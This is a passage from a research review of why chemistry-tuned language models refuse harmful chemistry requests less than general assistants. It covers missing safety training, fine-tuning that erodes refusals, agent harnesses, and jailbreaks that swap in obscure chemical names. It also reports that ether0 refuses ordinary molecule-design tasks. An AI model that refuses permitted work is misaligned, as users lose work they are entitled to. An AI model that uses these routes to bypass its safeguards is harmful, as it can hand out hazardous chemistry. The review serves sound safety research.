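The two filled cells differ in model, requests and judge. Filling in either empty cell would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the test. If ChemDFM-v1.5 also refused about 4% of SciKnowEval's requests, most of the apparent improvement would come from the test. A refusal rate near that of Llama3-8B-Inst would instead suggest that the newer version had become safer. The experiment would be easy to run, since both models are small and open.

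### Studies that tested only general assistants

Some studies of chemical safety can't compare refusal rates between chemistry-tuned and general models because they tested no chemistry-tuned ones. The clearest example is *ChemSafetyBench* (2024), for which Haochen Zhao and colleagues combined about 1,700 chemicals with more than 500 question templates to make over 30,000 prompts. They list ten models from the GPT, Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mixtral families and also report results for Vicuna-7B, another general model. They mention ChemLLM when introducing the field but didn't test it.

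This is a missed opportunity, because one of the experiments bears directly on what chemistry training does. When common chemical names were replaced with less familiar scientific names, the models gave more unsafe answers in the synthesis task, and this worked better than an automated jailbreak. A general assistant may fail here because it doesn't recognise the substance. A chemistry-tuned model has often been trained to translate between names, so it should recognise the substance more reliably. If it still complied, failure to recognise the substance would be an unlikely explanation.

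Haochen Zhao and colleagues also report that Llama 3 did exceptionally well at the synthesis task. They suggest that its developers' specialised tuning in chemistry may be the reason, but they don't test this explanation. The result doesn't show that chemistry training makes models safer, because Llama 3 is a broadly trained assistant and the tuning may have been safety work on chemical hazards, which is very different from training on reaction databases.

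Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 general models available by 10 July 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it updates only the general side of the comparison. The chemical tests measured what the models know about hazardous chemistry and how readily they refuse to provide it. For biological and chemical risks together, the lab couldn't rule out that most of the models belong in its "yellow zone", where it calls for stronger safeguards. So a year after most of SciKnowEval's assistants came out, general models still weren't a uniformly strict standard.

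Zhu and colleagues, in results published in March 2026, also found that general assistants differ widely. These are the models they single out among their 24. If a chemistry model refused none of their harmful chemistry requests, the gap would be 16 points with GPT-5.2 as the assistant and 92 with Gemini 3 Pro. The range in SciKnowEval was about as wide, so two years of new releases have not produced a typical assistant to compare chemistry models with.

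Chemistry models have also changed, and the table of gaps omits several newer ones, including ChemDFM-v2.0, the chemistry reasoning models ether0 and ChemDFM-R, and Intern-S1-Pro, which its developers describe as a trillion-scale scientific model. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark that breaks the harm in an answer into separately scored parts, cites the Intern-S1-Pro paper, but the citation is not evidence of how often the model refuses harmful requests.

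## Whether the chemistry models ever had strong safety training

The chemistry models in these tests may refuse so little because nobody ever taught them to. On this explanation the chemistry training did no damage, and the gap is just the difference between an assistant that had safety training and a model that didn't. The argument has three premises:

1. The developers started from base models, which had no safety training.
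2. The instruction data they added held few refusals or none.
3. A model with neither complies with most harmful requests.

If all three are true, the gap was there before the model learned any chemistry.

Jiang and colleagues suggest something similar for the medical model Med-LLaMA3-8B. They conjecture that models like this one, which developers build from a base model, get too little safety-focused training and end up as helpful but potentially harmful assistants. They did not test this, for example by evaluating LLaMA3-8B itself or giving Med-LLaMA3 more safety training. They also did not apply the explanation to ChemDFM-v1.5, which started from a base model too but did much better.

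### Which parents were base models

ChemDFM-13B, ChemDFM-v1.5-8B and LlaSMol were built from parent models without strong safety training, and the Galactica models had no parent to inherit it from. However, the parent of MolInst-Llama3-8B is a chat model that refused nearly all the harmful biology questions in SciKnowEval, so MolInst-Llama3-8B's low refusal rate needs another explanation. The published descriptions of SciGLM-6B, ChemLLM-20B and Intern-S1 don't establish whether their parents had strong safety training.

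It remains unclear which model ChemLLM-7B was built from, because Zhang and colleagues gave the product of their first tuning stage the same name as a public chat model, InternLM2-chat. In their results, they describe InternLM2-chat as having been through only the first phase of training, which fits a model they had tuned on 1.7 million general pairs better than a finished public release. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they meant their own intermediate model. If the public model was the starting point, ChemLLM-7B belongs with MolInst-Llama3.

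A base model may also have been trained on refusals, because people have posted chatbot conversations online since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Some researchers now add refusals on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned web passages scored as significantly harmful into pre-training dialogues in which an assistant explains why a request is inappropriate. The known parent models of ChemDFM, ChemLLM and LlaSMol are all older than that paper.

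ChemDFM-13B probably started with the least exposure to chatbot refusals. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Base LLMs refuse too* that LLaMA 1 7B was trained on text from before November 2022, so it can't have picked up anything from ChatGPT. ChemDFM's parent, LLaMA-13B, is a larger model from the same series, and the chemistry papers that Zhao and colleagues added date from before January 2022. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the parents of ChemDFM-v1.5 and LlaSMol, are more recent and could have learned some refusals from chatbot text.

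### Refusals that arrive with ordinary dialogue

None of the three teams lists any safety training data. LlaSMol trained only on chemistry tasks, so that training probably included little or no safety content. ChemLLM and ChemDFM also trained on general dialogue, and much of the available dialogue data came from safety-trained assistants. OpenOrca and UltraChat, two of ChemLLM's datasets, consist largely of text that OpenAI's models wrote. If a user in one of these datasets made an objectionable request, the recorded answer may well be a refusal.

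GPT-4 also wrote some of ChemLLM's chemistry data. Zhang and colleagues had it script conversations between a chemistry teacher and a colleague, and between a questioner and an expert who asks for missing details. Those scripts probably contain few refusals, since the exchanges were harmless and GPT-4 wrote both sides.

There is decent evidence that models can pick up refusals from other models' text. Vicuna-7B is a chat model tuned from LLaMA on people's conversations with ChatGPT. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (2024) counts the refusal phrases that several models use, and "I'm sorry" accounts for 50% of the cases with Vicuna and 52% with GPT-3.5. Similar wording is weak evidence alone, because GPT-4 and Claude 3 apologise a lot too. Vicuna's next most common phrase, "As an AI language model" (24%), is stronger evidence because hardly anyone wrote that about themselves before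 chatbots existed.

Models can also inherit habits more specific than a phrase from a teacher model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that on some prompts the first sentence of a model's reasoning determines whether it refuses, and that similar opening sentences consistently lead to different outcomes. The researchers found these patterns in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the patterns transferred to a Qwen model also trained on R1's outputs. The two had different parent models, so the patterns most likely came from R1's text.

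Safety training data written by one model family can also make a model from another family safer, though not reliably. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model gained 25.3% in safety after training on data that Qwen3-8B had written. Such transfers improved safety only occasionally, and all of them hurt the models' reasoning. ChemLLM's general dialogue was not safety data, so any effect on its safety should be weaker.

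*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) has the most useful experiment for this premise, in which the base model Gemma-2-9B was tuned on answers alone, without the matching requests. When the answers included refusals, the tuned model refused unsafe requests far more often than when they didn't. With enough data, its refusal rate approached that of a model trained on refusals paired with the unsafe requests. If a model can learn which requests to refuse from unpaired examples, scattered apologies in a general dialogue set could teach it quite a lot.

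The SciKnowEval results fit this. ChemDFM-13B and ChemLLM-7B, whose training included general dialogue, refused 75% and 43% of the harmful biology questions, while LlaSMol, which had no such training, refused no questions. ChemDFM-13B's refusals probably came from its general instruction data, because its parent model predates ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues don't name the sources of that data. LlaSMol also differs from the other two in its parent model and its ability to hold a conversation, and these differences could explain the gap instead.

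It is less obvious why ChemDFM would refuse three quarters of the biology questions and only 4% of the chemistry ones. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that refusal statements in training data lead models to rely on superficial cues, so that they confuse harmless requests with harmful ones that use similar words. A model trained this way might refuse the biology questions because of their alarming wording and answer the chemistry ones because theirs is blander, though nobody has tested this on ChemDFM.

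The premise that the data held "few refusals or none" is therefore unproven for ChemDFM and ChemLLM, and probably false for ChemDFM-13B. Even if only one in a thousand samples were a refusal, ChemDFM's roughly 5.4 million general instruction samples would contain about 5,400 refusals, and ChemLLM's 1.7 million general pairs would contain 1,700. Searching the datasets that Zhang and colleagues name for refusals would give an actual figure.

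### How often models without safety training refuse

Several groups have given base models plainly harmful requests in a simple format that labels one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant, and the models refused a fair number of them. The premise that models without safety training mostly comply is therefore too strong.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Source |
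|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, base | 13% | – | Kissane and colleagues |
| Several base models together | 48% | 3% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Chat models | 90% | 3% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 56% | 5.5% | Wang and colleagues |

The Olmo result is the most recent and the most detailed. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gave the model 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar language, and sampled eight answers to each. A classifier labelled refusal and harm separately. The model refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts, gave harmful answers to 27.3%, and did neither for about 16%. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would therefore overstate how often this model did harm. Its training text also contained refusals. The team collected 1,800 documents from Olmo's training sources with paragraphs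 that open with an apology, "I cannot" or "As an AI".

Pythia 12B is closer to what people usually mean by a base model, since its training text predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of the harmful requests and often produced nonsense. When Kissane and colleagues added a sentence describing the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, it refused 100%, but many of those were what they call "incompetent refusals". They saw the same thing in LLaMA 1 7B. A low refusal rate for ChemDFM-13B's parent model is therefore plausible, but any measured rate would depend heavily on the wording around the request.

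Base models can also look safe on tests that don't require a refusal. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), the researchers pre-trained a baseline model without their safety method, and only 9.9% of attacks on it succeeded in a text-completion test. With their method, between 1% and 3% succeeded.

Part of the reason may be that a mechanism for refusal can exist before safety training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depends on one direction in the model's internal activations. Kissane and colleagues found that the same direction already mediates refusal in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, and that chat training strengthened it. LLaMA 1 7B was an exception. They caution that little is public about the pre-training data for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5.

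Models tuned only for helpfulness are harder to use as evidence because the phrase can mean two things. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* uses "helpful-only" for models that developers train to comply with every request, however harmful, for example to measure dangerous capabilities. Nobody is known to have trained a chemistry model that way. The phrase can also describe models tuned only on harmless tasks with helpful answers, as LlaSMol was, so the better comparison is the Gemma model whose tuning data contained no refusals. That model refused much less than the version tuned on data with refusals, though not necessarily less than its base model.

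None of these prompts was specifically about chemistry, and most were blunt. The requests in SciKnowEval and SoSBench avoid alarming words or hide the danger in a compound's name, and even safety-trained models refuse them less often. The premise looks much better for these disguised requests. Zephyr-7B-beta, a general chat model tuned from the same base model as LlaSMol but without special chemistry training, broke the policy on 75.0% of Jiang and colleagues' chemistry requests and on 90.3% of the requests across all six subjects. Along with Med-LLaMA3's results, this is the best available sign that a model of this size with little safety training will comply with most requests of this kind.

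The argument needs only the weaker premise that base models refuse less often than safety-trained assistants, because a gap then exists before any chemistry training. The evidence for this premise is consistent, and on Kissane and colleagues' requests the difference was 42 points. But this premise doesn't explain the whole gap. If a base model refuses some requests and the chemistry model made from it refuses none, the later training removed a tendency to refuse, even though no developer had added it as safety training.

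### Why ChemDFM-v1.5 does better than larger assistants

In SoSBench, ChemDFM-v1.5-8B broke the policy on fewer chemistry requests than Llama-3.3-70B and several other much larger chat models. If weak initial safety training fully explained the chemistry models' results, ChemDFM should have been among the worst models in the benchmark.

ChemDFM and Med-LLaMA3-8B started from the same base model, with any refusals it had learned from the web, so the base model can't explain why ChemDFM did much better. The difference must come from later training, from how well each model understood the requests, or from the judge, since the gap widened when the judge's rules changed.

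Inherited refusals are the explanation that best fits the rest of the evidence. OpenDFM says it trained LLaMA-3-8B with the same procedure as the 13B model. If it also used the same data mixture, about two thirds of the instruction data were general, whereas Med-LLaMA3 may have had no instruction tuning at all. ChemDFM-v1.5 would then have had some safety training by accident, and premise 2 would be the false one.

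The main alternative explanation is that ChemDFM didn't recognise some of the compounds, though that seems less likely for it than for most models of its size. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the 13B version converted systematic chemical names into the right molecular formula 51% of the time, against 8.4% for GPT-4. But it got the full structure from the name only 11% of the time, and v1.5 may differ. GPT-4.1 rated 28% of all SoSBench prompts as naming the hazard in plain language, so recognising the hazard in those prompts took no special knowledge.

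The simplest way to decide between these explanations would be to read ChemDFM's safe answers. A large share of plain refusals would suggest inherited safety behaviour, whereas chatty, off-target answers would suggest ignorance. The judge's labels identify plain refusals, but Jiang and colleagues publish only violation totals.

Large assistants also differ in how much safety training they have had. A developer can release a chat model that has had some and still complies with half of a set of disguised chemistry requests. Among models with less safety training, knowing that a model had some doesn't reliably tell you whether it will refuse.

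### Whether LlaSMol's zero is about safety at all

LlaSMol satisfies the first two premises better than any other model tested, and it refused nothing in SciKnowEval. It may therefore seem to be the clearest confirmation of the whole argument.

LlaSMol may rarely answer in ordinary sentences, and a reply that consists of an unrelated molecule is neither a refusal nor compliance.

Poor ability can also make a model look safe. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, but a second model rated 96.2% of the refusals low quality and 0.4% high quality. The untuned model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of the harmless prompts. The researchers conclude that its apparent safety came mostly from its weak Hausa. Such a model scored as perfectly safe in their test but could score as perfectly unsafe in SciKnowEval,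 depending on whether the judge counted a useless answer as safe or unsafe.

LlaSMol's refusal rate of zero is evidence that the model has no tendency to refuse, as its training data would predict, but not that a model without safety training complies.

Yu and colleagues trained LlaSMol with low-rank adaptation, so removing the learned correction gives back Mistral-7B-v0.1 exactly. With little effort, a researcher could send both models the same harmful requests and have a person read the answers to see whether Mistral refuses any that LlaSMol doesn't.

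### What a base parent rules out

Chemistry training can't have removed safety training from Galactica or from the models built on base models, because they had none beforehand. Lost safety training therefore can't explain the low refusal rates of ChemDFM-13B or LlaSMol.

Chemistry data could still do harm in other ways. About a third of ChemDFM's instruction-tuning mixture was chemistry samples, all of which trained it to answer questions about chemicals directly. Any refusals in the general dialogue could have taught the model to refuse in general, while the chemistry samples taught it to answer chemistry questions. That would look much like its record in SciKnowEval.

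ChemLLM-7B allows a clearer test because it received general tuning before chemistry tuning. If it learned to refuse in the first stage, training on millions of chemistry pairs in the second could have weakened that. Zhang and colleagues compared the models from before and after the chemistry stage on chemistry, general knowledge and arithmetic, but did not test either on harmful requests.

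## What happens when a refusing model is adapted to chemistry

A weak starting point can't explain why MolInst-Llama3-8B refuses less often, because its parent was a safety-trained chat model. A second explanation is that the added training itself weakens refusal, even when none of the training examples is harmful. This loss is the part of the gap between the parent and the chemistry model.

### How harmless examples weaken refusal

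Each token of an answer depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with "I'm sorry, but" nearly always goes on to decline, and one that opens with "The first step is" nearly always goes on to help. Much of the decision therefore falls on the first few words. If $q$ is the probability that the answer to a harmful request opens with a refusal phrase, the overall chance of a refusal is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = q\,a + (1 - q)\,b,$$

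where $a$ is the chance that an answer with a refusal opening really declines, and $b$ is the chance that an answer with any other opening declines later on. With $a = 0.98$ and $b = 0.05$, a fall in $q$ from 0.9 to 0.05 cuts the refusal rate from 89% to 10%, although the model still continues each kind of opening exactly as it did before.

Tuning can lower $q$ without a single example about harm. For each training example, the loss includes the term $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the first token of the desired answer. The model computes a score $z_k$ for every possible token $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. For any token other than $y$,

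$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k,$$

so a training step pushes down the score of a refusal opening in proportion to the probability the model gives it at that moment. On a question about the formula of glucose, a safety-trained model gives "I'm sorry" almost no probability, and the push is tiny. On a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to store a toxic solvent, the probability might be one half, and an ordinary helpful answer then pushes hard against refusing.

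Chemistry training can also weaken refusals indirectly. The same weights produce the first words of every response, so training the model to open with a number or a molecule string on harmless requests can make it more likely to do the same on harmful ones. In a dataset like LlaSMol's, every sample has an answer, so millions of examples reinforce this tendency.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that tuning five models on harmful data lowered their probability of opening with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. Tuning on harmless chemistry data would probably lower it less.

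After tuning, the model still seems able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *DataShield* (2026) compared models' internal activations on harmful prompts before and after tuning on harmless data, scoring them along one direction for recognising harm and another for complying. Both scores rose, and harmful prompts stayed clearly separable from harmless ones. The paper concludes that the tuned model can still tell the two apart but is more inclined to comply. If the same holds for chemistry tuning, a chemistry model may recognise a dangerous request and answer it anyway.

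### The original experiments

The finding goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on three public instruction datasets with no harmful intent, Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct. Alpaca and Dolly contain general requests with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to talk about images. The team trained each model for one pass through the data and used the developer's recommended settings for Llama.

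The models received 330 harmful instructions before and after adaptation, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the rates below count only answers that got a 5.

| Model | Tuning data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
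| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The smallest increase is from 2 harmful answers to 40, which is far too large to be due to chance. The same model has different starting rates because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction given before a conversation.

Fine-tuning on harmless data left most of the safety behaviour in place, whereas ten explicitly harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to nearly any harmful instruction. The damage from harmless data was also uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the worst affected categories. None of these concerns weapons or drugs, so the average rates may overstate the loss on chemistry requests.

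Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally damaged safety more, but more passes through the data didn't necessarily. Qi and colleagues suspect that overtrained models got worse at answering harmful requests. A narrowly tuned chemistry model could likewise give few harmful answers even if it never refuses.

They offer two possible causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so that more training on helpfulness makes the model less harmless. The second fits the *DataShield* result better, because a model that had forgotten how to recognize harm shouldn't separate harmful prompts so cleanly.

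### What later work adds

Later groups have repeated the result on other models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises experiments in which fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened the safety of the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. It also cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, weakened the safety of Llama-2-7b-chat.

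GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a closer analogue of chemistry tuning than Alpaca because it covers a narrow subject with definite answers. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers took two versions of Llama-3-8B with different safety training, tuned both on 7,473 GSM8K problems, and tested them on AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. The refusal rate fell by about three quarters, from 60.6% to 16.2%, in the version trained to give a fixed refusal, and by about half, from 67.7% to 34.2%, in the version trained with the researchers' own method. The kind of safety training a model has had can matter as much as the data it is later tuned on.

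Tuning on a professional subject has similar effects. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a model tuned on medical questions answered 79% of them correctly, but 33% to 38% of the attacks on it succeeded across three safety tests. In the same paper, tuning on OpenOrca, one of ChemLLM's general datasets, lowered refusal rates to between 60.5% and 65.5%. Some of OpenOrca's answers may be refusals, so the same dataset could raise a base model's refusal rate and lower a chat model's.

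Safety losses accumulate when a model is tuned repeatedly. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports adapting Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, law, code, finance and general science in turn. The safety score ended at about 25 with ordinary low-rank adaptation, compared with 81.6 with the paper's protective method. The reported loss with ordinary adaptation was 15.9 points per step over three subjects and 13.3 over five. If those are averages, the score started near 91, fell to about 44 after code, and lost another 19 points over finance and science together. General science is the closest of these subjects to chemistry, but it came last, when the model had few refusals left to lose, and its training used only 5,000 examples.

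Some harmless training data degrade safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work which found that tuning on harmless examples degraded safety when the examples were chosen for their resemblance to harmful data inside the model. Its own method rewrites harmless instructions until a safety-trained model tends to refuse them, then pairs them with their ordinary answers. The derivative above is large for these pairs. A chemistry dataset could contain such examples by accident, since chemists ask harmless questions about toxic and explosive substances. But most of LlaSMol's tasks resemble predicting a reaction's product, which a chat model is unlikely to refuse. A dataset of laboratory safety questions might therefore degrade safety more than a much larger dataset of molecule translations, though no known study has tested this.

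A tuned model can also pass one safety test and fail another. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that some tuned models behaved safely on AdvBench but still gave harmful answers to other plain requests, and it introduced a second test set, DirectHarm4, for that reason. A clean result on a general test would therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles requests that hide the danger in a compound's name.

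### Mixing refusals back in

If the damage comes partly from data in which every request gets an answer, adding some refusals should reduce it. Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into Alpaca before tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 250 examples reduced the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 gave about the same rate (22.1%), still well above the untuned model's 5.5%.

Others had more success with larger numbers of safety examples. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The model's harmfulness score on DirectHarm4 was 18.9 with 100 safety examples in the training data and 11.8 with 2,500. Its score on the biomedical task was nearly the same in both cases (78.3 and 78.5).

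*SafeMol* used about 3,000 examples to train the molecular model Omni-Mol to refuse harmful requests. Around 2,000 examples, equal to 0.14% of Omni-Mol's training data, produced most of the safety gain. But the training also made Omni-Mol refuse 11% to 16% of harmless requests for experimental procedures, up from none before.

LlaSMol's training mix had no such examples. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that they can't prevent their models from generating harmful content.

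### The nearest thing to a chemistry experiment

The direct test would measure a safety-trained chat model's refusals before and after tuning it on a chemistry dataset such as Mol-Instructions or SMolInstruct (LlaSMol's training set). No published experiment of this kind has turned up. The best substitute is a pair of models, Llama3-8B-Inst and MolInst-Llama3-8B, that Feng and colleagues tested in SciKnowEval but didn't compare with each other.

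Feng and colleagues don't say which model MolInst-Llama3-8B was adapted from. The model card for the molecule version lists Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the parent, so the pair is matched if that is the version they ran.

| Measure in SciKnowEval | Llama3-8B-Inst | MolInst-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chemistry questions refused | 198 of 454 (43.6%) | 7 of 454 (1.5%) |
| Harmful biology questions refused | 292 of 297 (98.3%) | 45 of 297 (15.2%) |
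| Biology laboratory safety exam, correct | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Questions on biology papers, correct | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Average rank on safety (L4), chemistry | 12.00 | 15.33 |
| Average rank on safety (L4), all subjects | 11.80 | 16.80 |
| Average rank on reasoning (L3), all subjects | 14.73 | 12.41 |

Refusals by MolInst-Llama3-8B fell by 42 points in chemistry and 83 in biology. The model still worked as an assistant, answering ordinary biology questions almost as well as its parent. It also did as well as its parent on the laboratory safety exam, so it kept its knowledge of safety rules but lost most of its refusals. This is broadly consistent with the *DataShield* result.

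The average chemistry ranks hide most of MolInst-Llama3-8B's near-total loss of refusals. Its average rank of 15.33 over three tasks means its ranks add up to 46. It was joint 22nd on refusal, so its ranks on the toxicity and laboratory safety tasks add up to 24. Its parent's ranks add up to 36, and the parent's refusal rate puts it between 6th and 11th on that task, which leaves 25 to 30 for the other two. The tuned model therefore ranked slightly better than its parent on the two knowledge tasks combined, which partly offset the loss of refusals in its average.

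Gemini 1.5 Pro and MolInst-Llama3-8B are 80.4 points apart. Roughly half of that gap, 38.3 points, is between Gemini and Llama3-8B-Inst, so it existed before any molecular tuning. The other 42.1 points are between Llama3-8B-Inst and MolInst-Llama3-8B.

This is an observation of two released models, not a controlled experiment. It involves one parent model, one dataset and one set of questions, and the judge's rule for a refusal is unknown. It also can't show that chemistry mattered, since tuning on school mathematics did comparable damage to another Llama 3 model. Testing this would require tuning a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for as long on a harmless subject unrelated to chemistry.

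### Pairs that are not matched

The two pairs that Feng and colleagues compared on ability don't show how chemistry adaptation changes refusal, because neither chat model is the parent of the chemistry model it was paired with. ChemDFM-13B refused harmful chemistry questions 41.6 points less often than Llama2-13B-Chat, and LlaSMol refused them 10.8 points less often than Mistral-7B-Inst.

Llama2-13B-Chat belongs to a later generation than the base model ChemDFM was built on, so the two differ in pre-training and safety training as well as chemistry training. The 41.6-point gap between them therefore doesn't measure how much less often a model refuses after chemistry training.

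LlaSMol and Mistral-7B-Inst are more closely related, but neither was made from the other. Mistral AI tuned its base model into an assistant, and Yu and colleagues tuned the same base model into LlaSMol, so the 10.8-point difference compares the results of two kinds of tuning. Mistral-7B-Inst also already refused few harmful requests. Kim and Kim report that a later version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests.

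Chemistry tuning can only remove refusals that the parent model already makes. Shanghai AI Lab tested general models on the harmful chemistry questions from SciKnowEval and SoSBench and found that most of them complied with explicitly harmful requests. A developer who starts from one of those models will see only a small drop in refusals after chemistry tuning, however damaging the tuning is.

### Two more chemistry models with chat relatives

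*SafeMol* tests models on 100 harmful requests, two for each of 50 hazardous molecules. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct attempted none of them, while Omni-Mol v2 attempted 50% when it saw only text and 92% when it also received the molecule's structure as a graph. These results may not be a before-and-after comparison, because the model paper, *Omni-Mol* (2025), gives the parent as "LLaMA 3.2-1B" without saying whether that is the base or the chat version.

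Even if the tuning started from the chat version, the comparison wouldn't show a loss of safety alone, because the tuning would have turned a model that declines requests for procedures, harmful or not, into one that mostly complies.

The harmful requests use the same instruction wording as Omni-Mol's training data. When the researchers switched to six instructions it hadn't been trained on, the share of requests it attempted fell from 50% to 14% with text alone, but only from 92% to 85% with the graph. The model may have partly learned to answer anything in the training format. It may also just have understood the new instructions less well.

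The other model, ether0, went the opposite way. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, started from the chat model Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 and applied reinforcement learning on 640,730 chemistry problems whose answers are molecules or reactions. The reward for a response was in most cases

$$r = \text{format reward} \times \text{accuracy reward},$$

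with each factor equal to 0 or 1. A refusal gets no accuracy reward and therefore scores 0, so the training should discourage refusing wherever the model can sometimes find the right answer.

*MolRGen* (2026) found that ether0 refused too often. On its benchmark of ordinary molecule design tasks, the model declined at least once on 983 of 1,000 prompts, saying the result might be harmful. About 11% of attempts to generate a molecule ended in refusal. The two figures are compatible if each prompt had about 35 independent attempts, since $1 - 0.89^{35} \approx 0.98$. The paper attributes the refusals to overly conservative safety measures, which makes sense because the chemistry reward alone would be unlikely to produce them.

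So a chemistry model adapted from a chat model can end up refusing harmless work. That doesn't show how it handles harmful requests, and there are no refusal figures for the original chat model on the same prompts.

### The same weights in a chemistry agent

Many developers adapt a general assistant to chemistry without changing its weights, by putting it inside an agent harness. The harness is a layer of instructions and software that gives the model context, databases and chemistry tools and lets it work through a task in several steps. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests in this setup.

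One study compared four of OpenAI's GPT models on their own with the same models in each of five published harnesses. The 50 harmful requests come from Zhu and colleagues' *SafeSci* benchmark and ask for changes that would make a compound more harmful. Each system answered every request three times. Three judges, all running on GPT-5.5, assessed the answers, and a separate keyword search counted explicit refusals.

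In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in three tries. The second is the average refusal rate.

| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% / 99% | 4% / 94% | 10% / 89% | 4% / 46% |
| CACTUS | 4% / 82% | 8% / 80% | 14% / 87% | 2% / 58% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% / 84% | 8% / 73% | 10% / 67% | 4% / 65% |
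| Biomni | 24% / 78% | 14% / 83% | 8% / 75% | 4% / 57% |
| STELLA | 2% / 95% | 4% / 87% | 8% / 67% | 2% / 43% |
| DrugAgent | 72% / 19% | 50% / 39% | 28% / 25% | 4% / 9% |

With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 2% to 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. The model was unchanged, so neither a weak start nor lost safety training can explain the increase. A system's instructions, tools and way of breaking up tasks are a third possible cause of a gap between a chemistry system and a general assistant.

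Each request accounts for 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The rise from 2% to 20% is an increase from 1 request to 10. If that 1 request is among the 10, nine requests changed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. The rise from 4% to 14% for GPT-5.5 in Biomni could come from as few as five changed requests, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

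GPT-6-Luna gave harmful answers between 2% and 4% of the time in every harness, but its explicit refusals fell from 46% on its own to 9% in DrugAgent. Judged by refusals alone, it would look 37 points less safe in DrugAgent, even though its harmful answers did not increase. Lee and colleagues point out that the totals don't show what the remaining answers contained. Some may have been incomplete or wrong.

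The quality of the harmful answers is also uncertain for the other models. DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 gave the most answers that the judges called harmful, but it scored only 28% on 50 graduate-level science questions, against 62% for GPT-5.2 alone. No chemist checked whether those harmful answers would work. ChemToolAgent and Biomni are more worrying because they raised GPT-5.2's science score (to 68% and 70%) and also made it give more harmful answers. STELLA raised the score to 76% with no extra harmful answers, so a harness can improve a model's science without weakening its refusals.

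Under adversarial prompting, harnesses raised the rate of harmful answers in some combinations and lowered it in others, with several large rises under an adaptive attack. When Lee and colleagues switched off the tools or the memory in two harnesses under that attack, the rate changed by 6 points or less and sometimes rose. Tools alone therefore don't seem to explain the large rises, though the researchers call these tests exploratory and say they don't know which parts of a harness matter.

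One possible explanation is that a harness may require the model to begin its answer with a plan or a tool call, and a model that has already begun to plan is less likely to decline. This would lower $q$ in the same way that tuning does, but without changing the weights. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, and the differences between the five harnesses would be a good place to start.

GPT-5.2's near-perfect refusal record on its own also needs some caution. It refused 99% of the 50 requests here, but Zhu and colleagues found that it refused only 16% of the harmful chemistry requests in their full test. The difference must come from the choice of requests, the surrounding instructions or the way refusals were counted. A harness can do little to reduce refusals on requests that GPT-5.2 already answers.

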